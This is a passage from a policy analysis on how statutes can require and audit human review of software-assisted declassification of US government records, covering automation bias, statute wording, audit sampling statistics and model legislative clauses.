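Green's 2021 paper on oversight rules starts from evidence of this kind, that people often can't do the checking that policies assign to them. He then argues that the promise of a human check makes faulty software look legitimate to legislators and the public without correcting its mistakes, so an agency can adopt a program it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

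In State's test on the 1997 cables, the software would have released 346 cables that reviewers had withheld. Congress might refuse to let such a program release cables by itself but accept it if a reviewer signs every release. If the reviewers then catch few of the mistakes, most of the mistaken releases will continue, and the agency can point to the signatures when anyone complains.

The objection is strongest where the rule leads an agency to use software it would otherwise have rejected. It is weaker where the agency would use the software anyway, as State did without any statute. Then even a reader who catches half the misses is an improvement, as long as Congress doesn't treat the signature as proof that the software works.

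People who favor human review can reply that better-designed checks would catch more mistakes. Which design helps depends on why reviewers miss them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a program without looking at easily available evidence from people who see contrary evidence and defer to the program anyway. Making reviewers open every record might help with the first problem but not the second.

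**Training.** Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong suggestions in 9 percent of trials. That percentage seems to be out of all those trials, including ones with correct advice, so the public probably followed more than 9 percent of the wrong suggestions.

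The researchers think that the cadets' military and AI training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft, with 77 percent right in practice rounds against 52 percent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. For declassification, knowing the subject may matter at least as much as knowing about AI. The cadets deferred to the adviser nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested, although the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. An agency that assures reviewers its software is well tested could make them less careful.

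The content of the training also seems to matter. In an experiment with a decision-support dashboard, people checked more thoroughly after learning that the system could make errors, but not after learning that they were responsible for the decision. Other research has found that having to answer to other people reduces automation bias. Naming a responsible official in a statute may therefore not produce careful checking unless someone asks that official to explain decisions.

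Software could show evidence instead of a verdict by highlighting the CIA paragraph in our cable and displaying the matching entry in the guide. The reviewer would then have to decide whether to release or withhold the paragraph. The Sandia experiment doesn't test this, because its programs showed a verdict along with the evidence. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis wrote in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) that researchers still needed to find out which explanations help reviewers.

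This approach is better suited to flagged records than to those passed for release, because a program can point to the passage that triggered the flag but not to a secret it failed to detect. For passed records, it might help more to show the reviewer related documents together, so that a name or date in one explains a vague reference in another. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* reports that grouping documents made reviewers more efficient when the software also learned from their decisions.

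A supervisor can measure what share of sensitive records a reviewer catches by planting some with a false "release" label. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. With 200 planted records, an observed catch rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from 50 percent. Reading the 200 records would take less than seven hours. More frequent planting might also keep reviewers alert by making sensitive records less rare.

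The planted records have to be as hard to spot as the software's real misses, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. State's 346 cables would be a good source once senior reviewers had established which of them contain secrets. Reviewers may worry about how managers will use their scores. McDonald and colleagues warned that if a system logs what reviewers do, the reviewers would need reassurance that nobody could use the data against them.

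If a trusting first reader leaves 1,000 sensitive records in the release pile, a second reader who works independently, can't see the program's answer, and catches 80 percent of those records will leave 200. The second reading doubles the work to 38.9 reviewer-years. Hiding the program's answer from a single reader would achieve most of the improvement with half the reading, leaving 400. Going from 400 to 200 would cost about $7,300 for each additional release prevented.

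A reviewer who receives only the records that the program passed knows the program's answer even if the label is removed from the screen. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in the 125,800 flagged records, which would add 2.8 reviewer-years of work if nobody was otherwise going to read them. Mixing would also help by raising the share of sensitive records from one in 437 to one in 50.

Reviewers may read more slowly without the software's predictions, however. The Glasgow participants worked 72 percent faster with the imperfect predictions than with none. If predictions speed up professionals as much, and the estimate of 19.4 reviewer-years assumed that reviewers could see them, reading the passed records without predictions would take about 33 reviewer-years.

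A senior reviewer would also have to settle disagreements between the reader and the program. If the reader catches 80 percent of all sensitive records and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, the two will disagree about roughly 128,000 of the million records. Most of these will be the program's false alarms. At two minutes each, settling them would add another 2.9 reviewer-years.

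## Writing a review requirement and checking that it works

A law requiring human review has to specify which records it covers, which decisions need a check, what counts as a check, who is responsible for it, what happens at the deadline, what agencies must report and when the rule expires. Existing statutes and bills contain wording for most of these choices, but some of it has flaws that a drafter could easily copy.

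### Which records

Congress could require human review of every record that software helps to assess, or only of files in which one mistaken release would do exceptional harm, such as those on weapon design or living informants. A broad rule is harder to evade, but reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless records. A narrow rule would let them focus on the most sensitive files, but someone would have to pick those files before anyone had read them. Secrets also turn up in unexpected places, as information about nuclear storage sites did in State Department files.

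A rule that applies only when an agency uses software needs a definition of software. If the definition covered only machine learning, an agency could avoid the rule with a keyword search, which may well be less accurate. S. 1865, the U.S. Senate's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023), has a better test, covering automated systems that "determine or substantially influence" a decision. An agency couldn't escape it by having someone sign whatever the program proposed.

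The rest of that bill would not apply to declassification. It covers only decisions about the status, rights, property or wellbeing of particular people or groups, and only if they affect access to things like jobs, housing or benefits. The definition mentions "a score or classification", but "classification" there means sorting people, not keeping information secret.

### Why an order's number is not enough

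In the current U.S. Code, the Kyl amendment applies to records declassified under "Executive Order No. 13526", without adding "or any successor order". If a President replaced that Obama order with a new one, even with identical wording, agencies could argue that the page-by-page rule no longer covered any records.

This has already happened once. The amendment cited Clinton's order, which Obama revoked in December 2009, and Congress didn't update the citation until December 2014, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Agencies seem to have obeyed the page-by-page rule in the meantime, since the National Declassification Center was still blaming it for delays. A researcher who wanted unread files opened could have argued that the rule had lapsed.

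*Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) would have given the argument some support. The Supreme Court explained there that a statute citing another law by title or section number normally adopts the version in force when the statute was enacted, while a reference to a general subject includes later changes to the law. A court might treat a citation to a numbered executive order like a citation to a title or section number.

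Congress can avoid the problem by adding the phrase "or any successor order". An older copy of the U.S. Code shows that the statute creating the Public Interest Declassification Board used this phrase when it referred to Clinton's order, so the statute still worked after Obama replaced that order. The Code now gives the newer order's number and keeps the phrase. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also used the phrase in this year's bill.

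The phrase "or successor order" doesn't protect against careless copying. In the U.S. Code, the 2023 provision on old records that turn up during requests cites the Obama order "or successor order", then calls it "Executive Order 12526" a few lines later. An editor's footnote suggests the number should probably be 13526. The National Archives' online copy of the Kyl amendment is also unsafe to use as the basis for an amendment, because it is U.S. Code text that still has the revoked order's number.

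The phrase "or any successor order" also doesn't help if the new order contains no automatic declassification or moves it into a separate directive. A drafter can cover that case by adding a reference to any other rule under which classification ends with the passage of time.

### Which decisions

A mandate can require reviewers to check release decisions to protect secrets, withholding decisions to protect access, or both. For the State Department's 1998 cables, checking the releases would have taken about 51 times as much reading as checking the withholdings. A rule about release also needs to cover records that lose their classification without anyone making a decision. The wording "no record may lose its classification" would cover them, but "no agency may declassify" might not.

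If software concludes that our cable contains no CIA information, nobody sends it to the CIA, and the CIA cannot object. A rule meant to prevent wrongful release should therefore require a check on the easily overlooked decision not to refer a document.

The law should also tell reviewers what to do when they are unsure. Baron and colleagues wrote that reviewers handling Freedom of Information Act requests care much more about finding all the exempt material than about wrongly flagging other material. Declassification reviewers probably have the same priority, and a law that only requires review would not change it.

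The U.S. Senate's *Classification Reform Act of 2023*, a bill that did not become law, would instead have required officials to declassify where there was "significant doubt" that the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest. Clinton's order once contained two provisions on significant doubt, but President George W. Bush removed both in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. A statute would have been harder to change than an executive order. The bill's rule suits ordinary diplomatic reporting, but for a possible weapon design, most legislators would presumably want officials to choose secrecy when in doubt.

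### What counts as review

"Review" could mean reading the record, approving the program's proposal, or approving the method the program uses to decide. Only someone who reads the record can find a secret that the program missed. Approving proposals is quicker, but the experiments at Glasgow and Sandia suggest that people shown a wrong answer often accept it. Approving the method takes very little time, but doing only that can't catch a mistake in any particular cable.

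None of the four texts below would clearly require a person to read every record before its release.

| Text | Who has to act | What they have to do | What weakens the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyl amendment | The agency that holds the record | Review it page by page | An exception for records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear information, and no mention of a person |
| Classification Reform Act | The Director of National Intelligence | Promote automation, with human input | Input only "as necessary for key policy decisions" |
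| S. 1865 | An individual working for the agency | Review the decision independently of the automated process | Only "as appropriate", and only for decisions about people |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | Understand its limits and be able to override it | No general duty to check each output, and an exclusion for national security |

The Classification Reform Act would have required human input into policy, not into the review of individual records, so an official could have complied by approving a cut-off once. The sponsors seem to have wanted this, because the same section would have required the Director to fund technology that automates declassification review.

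Senator Gary Peters said S. 1865 would "ensure there is a human review" of harmful decisions by AI, MeriTalk reported when his committee approved the bill 10 to 1. The bill's text is weaker. It would have required the White House budget office to issue guidance on how agencies *shall* set up appeals and *should* offer a review by a person, "as appropriate". An agency could have decided that human review was rarely appropriate. The bill is defunct, according to AGORA's *TAG Act* entry, but its requirement that the reviewer be independent of the automated process is worth borrowing.

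Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) describes oversight in the most detail. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Their makers must design them so that overseers can interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, reject a result and stop the system. For most systems, overseers don't have to look at each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

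Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European archive's declassification program would probably fall outside the Act. If the archive also used the program to find personal data in ordinary files, the exclusion might not apply, but Article 14 would cover the program only if it fit one of the high-risk categories. An American drafter could still copy the two-person rule, the only part of Article 14 that requires someone to check a specific output.

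### Who answers for the decision

Reviewers can answer for the records they read but not for a cut-off they didn't choose, and an agency head who can answer for the program won't have read any of the cables. A law could therefore divide the responsibility by requiring reviewers to record their names and decisions, and a senior official to approve the cut-off and sign the measured error rates.

The Classification Reform Act has wording that could be used for the reviewers' part of the requirement, although it would have applied to officials who classify information rather than those who release it. Classifiers would have had to identify themselves and justify each new classification in writing, but a short note of the reason would have been enough when they repeated an existing secret in a new document. Short notes are realistic for declassification too, because a reviewer who withholds our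 cable could cite an entry in the guide in a few seconds, whereas writing an essay on each of 100,000 cables would take years.

The bill would also have required an agency head who wanted to keep information classified for 50 years to get the agreement of the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) or, failing that, the President. If ISOO also had to agree when an official certifies low-risk files for release, the official would share the blame for a mistake and might certify more files.

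### Deadlines, reports and expiry

The law should state what happens to records that nobody has read in time. Otherwise, courts would have to decide whether the review mandate or the 25-year rule prevails. Under the Classification Reform Act, permanent records would have lost their classification at 50 years "whether or not the records have been reviewed". An agency head could have postponed this for ten years at a time, but only to protect human sources or information useful for weapons of mass destruction, and would have had to tell Congress why within 30 days.

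Congress can easily require too much or too little reporting. This year's bill from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence would require immediate notice of certain declassifications, with a copy of the information. That is manageable for a few unusual decisions but useless for 100,000 cables a year, which no committee would read. For bulk releases, Congress needs to know how many records people read, how often they rejected the software's proposal, and how many wrongful releases and withholdings appeared in a sample. Publishing these figures would also let researchers compare agencies.

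S. 1865, a U.S. Senate bill, would have given the checking to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. The reports would have been due within two years and "biannually" after that, which means twice a year. The bill uses "biennially", meaning every two years, for updates to the guidance, so the sponsors probably intended the same interval for the reports and could have made that clear by writing "every two years".

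The whole bill would have expired after ten years, while the Kyl amendment has no expiry date. Ten years is a long time for a rule based on software's error rates. If Congress set the rule to expire after five or six years and asked for the auditors' report a year before then, it would have recent evidence when deciding whether to renew.

### Four designs compared

These choices combine into four basic designs: people read every record; people read only the high-risk records; software releases records and people audit a sample; or a named official certifies a whole series as safe. The table applies them to the earlier pile of a million records, 20,000 of them sensitive. As before, the program flags 125,800 records and misses 2,000 sensitive ones. Readers take two minutes per record, catch 80 percent of the sensitive records and wrongly withhold 2 percent of the harmless ones, whatever the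 program proposed.

| Design | Reviewer-years | Sensitive records released | Harmless records withheld | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record read, reader decides | 22.2 | 4,000 | 19,600 | The reader |
| Every record read, release only if reader and program agree | 22.2 | 400 | 125,200 | The reader, and whoever set the cut-off |
| Only flagged records read, reader decides | 2.8 | 5,600 | 2,200 | The reader for flagged records, whoever set the cut-off for the rest |
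| Release by software, with 3,000 records audited | 0.07 | 2,000, if the release goes ahead | 107,800 | The official who signs the audit |
| Certification of whole series | Very few | 200 | 580,200 | The certifying official |

The certification row is based on an official who certifies series containing 400,000 of the records, of which one in 2,000 is sensitive, and leaves the rest closed. A bolder official would release more records, both sensitive and non-sensitive.

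In this example, the program finds 90 percent of the sensitive records and the reader finds 80 percent, so giving the reader the final say on every record releases twice as many sensitive records as letting the program decide alone. Requiring both to agree before a record is released cuts the number of sensitive records released to 400, but the records the program wrongly flags stay closed. Under that rule, reading the flagged records can't change the outcome, so the agency could skip them and save 2.8 reviewer-years, unless it needs to include them to keep the reader from knowing which records the program flagged.

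Reading only the flagged records gives the best access and the worst protection in the table. If two readers had to agree independently before clearing a flagged record, about 2,700 sensitive records would be released instead of 5,600. The work would double, but only to 5.6 reviewer-years, and the number of harmless records withheld would rise only to about 4,300.

Certification depends on what "highly unlikely" means, which the Kyl amendment doesn't quantify, and on whether the test applies to each record or to the whole series. Suppose each record in a series of 100,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a secret. Any given record is highly unlikely to contain one, but the series almost certainly contains about 100. Even if the chance per record were one in 100,000, there would be a 63 percent chance that the series contained at least one. A drafter who wants to exempt whole series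 should set a maximum rate of secrets and require sampling to show that a series falls below it.

### What a sample can prove

An auditor who finds no mistakes in a random sample has not shown that there are none in the pile. If a share *q* of the records is sensitive, the chance that all *n* records in the sample are harmless is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5 percent and solving for *q* gives approximately

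*q* = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, a clean sample would turn up less than 5 percent of the time, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

| Records sampled, no errors found | Error rate is below | Sensitive records possible in a million | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 hours |
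| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10,000 hours |

The size of the pile hardly matters until the sample includes a large part of it. If the pile contains only a million records, a clean sample of about 260,000 is enough to limit the errors to 10.

The State Department's second check of its 1998 cables covered 2,037 of those marked for release. Even if reviewers had agreed with every decision, the roughly 97,000 cables that the department accepted without human review could still have included about 140 mistakes.

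Readers' mistakes raise the limit further. If readers catch only a share *r* of the sensitive records they review, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*). If they catch half, a clean sample of 3,000 limits the rate to 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. An agency can estimate *r* by planting test records.

An audit that allows no mistakes can fail good software. A program that misses 100 secrets in a million records would fail a 3,000-record audit 26 percent of the time, because at least one of the 100 would turn up in the sample. The auditor could instead sample 6,300 records and allow up to two mistakes. Passing this audit would establish the same limit of 0.1 percent, and the good program would fail less than 3 percent of the time. The program in the earlier million-record example would almost certainly fail either audit.

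Sampling works badly for rare, serious mistakes. If a million documents include one weapon design, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. To be 95 percent sure of finding it, someone would have to read 95 percent of the documents. Sampling also counts every mistake equally, so a report of "fewer than 1,000 errors" could mean hundreds of trivial ones or a single one that helps another country build a bomb.

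Sampling more heavily where the worst secrets are likely to be is a partial remedy. If 100,000 of the records come from offices that handled intelligence, finding no secrets in a sample of 3,000 of them puts the upper limit for that group at about 100. The other offices would need their own sample. For the gravest secrets, even that limit is too high, and it is safer to exclude files that might contain them from the design.

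An audit can stop a mistaken release only if it happens before the release. If the auditors sample cables already on State's website, they can only measure the damage.

### When another reading is worth its price

In 2018, Douglas Oard, Fabrizio Sebastiani and Jyothi Vinjumur published one version of a method for deciding which documents people should read when reviewing documents for a lawsuit, in *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege in E-Discovery*. The method adds the cost of reviewers to the cost of mistakes, and people read a document only if that is expected to lower the total. In a simulation that used news stories in place of legal documents, the total was lower than with the alternatives they tried.

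The same reasoning works for declassification. Another reading of a record that would otherwise be released is worthwhile if

*q* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *W*

As before, *q* is the chance that the record is sensitive, *r* is the reader's catch rate, and *c* is the cost of reading the record. The new terms are *L*, the harm from a wrongful release; *f*, the share of harmless records the reader wrongly withholds; and *W*, the harm from a wrongful withholding.

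Suppose a reading costs $1.67 (two minutes at $50 an hour) and wrongly withholding a record does $50 of harm. The harm figure is only a placeholder, because a document lost to historians has no market price. If each reader works independently and catches 80 percent of what is left, the readings of the records the program passed compare as follows.

| Reading | Sensitive records left beforehand | How common they are | Worthwhile if a wrongful release does more harm than |
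|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 1 in 437 | $1,460 |
| Second | 400 | 1 in 2,140 | $7,100 |
| Third | 80 | 1 in 10,500 | $34,900 |

Each reader removes four fifths of the secrets that remain, so another reading is justified only if a released secret would do about five times as much harm as was needed to justify the previous reading. The agency where at least five people check each record would need to believe that its secrets are very valuable or that its readers miss many of them.

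The model can also be used to argue against letting someone clear records. If a single reader has the final say on the 125,800 flagged records, the public gains about 105,600 harmless ones and 3,600 secrets get out. If a harmless record is worth $50, the gain outweighs the harm only if the average secret does less than about $1,400 of damage. If a harmless record is worth $500, that limit rises to about $14,600.

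Under the model, if one mistake would do $100 million of harm, every record is worth reading even when only one in 30 million is that dangerous. An auditor would need to check about 90 million records and find no such secrets to show that the rate is lower, so no sampling audit can justify leaving these files unread.

### Two model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, and neither is taken from a bill. The first requires people to read every record in a narrow group of files:

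> (a) No covered record may lose its classification or be released until a trained employee has read all of it, without seeing any decision proposed by software, and has recorded their name and decision.
>
> (b) A record is covered if it belongs to a file series that the Secretary of Energy or the Director of National Intelligence has listed as likely to contain nuclear weapon information or the identity of a living human source.
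>
> (c) This section applies to automatic declassification under Executive Order 13526, any successor order, and any other rule that ends classification with the passage of time.
>
> (d) If nobody has read a covered record by its deadline, it stays classified for up to three more years. The agency shall publish the number of such records each year.

The clause could fail because of the list in (b). A cautious Director could list nearly every series, which would bring back page-by-page review for almost everything. A careless Director could leave out the files that matter, and the clause doesn't protect secrets in unlisted series. An agency could also comply with (a) by having staff turn pages at 450 an hour, since the clause sets no standard for how well they read. If Congress provides no money for reviewers, (d) only delays the problem for three years, after which the most dangerous files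 in the archive lose their classification unread.

The second clause lets software release records, subject to an audit:

> An agency may release a batch of records based on software's decisions only if a random sample shows, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 still need protection. The Information Security Oversight Office shall define the batch before the software runs, draw the sample, and draw a separate sample of the records that the software withheld. Trained employees shall read both samples without seeing the software's decisions, and the Office shall settle any cases where their decisions differ from the software's. The Office shall adjust the results for the share of sensitive records that these employees miss in tests. If a batch fails, its records stay classified for up to one year while the agency reads them or corrects the software. A named senior official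 shall sign the results. The Office shall publish the results of every sample, including failed ones, with separate rates for wrongful release and wrongful withholding. This section does not apply to files that the law requires a person to read in full, and it expires after six years.

Publishing the failed samples keeps an agency from drawing new ones until one passes by chance. A program with an error rate right at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one audit and a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. Subsection (d) keeps a failed batch from losing its classification on December 31.

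ISOO might not have the staff to define batches and settle disputes for every agency. It already inspects declassification programs, and a notice from ISOO (2026) gives agencies guidance on using classified information with AI, but these new duties would be much more work. If ISOO fell behind, agencies would press Congress to let them audit themselves.

An agency could also stay under the clause's limit by putting a few dangerous files into a large batch of harmless ones. Of the documents with nuclear information that the Energy Department found in released files, 338 came from a single Army file series. If nobody had listed that series for full reading, a batch of a million records could have included all 338, or about one record in 3,000, and still passed its audit.
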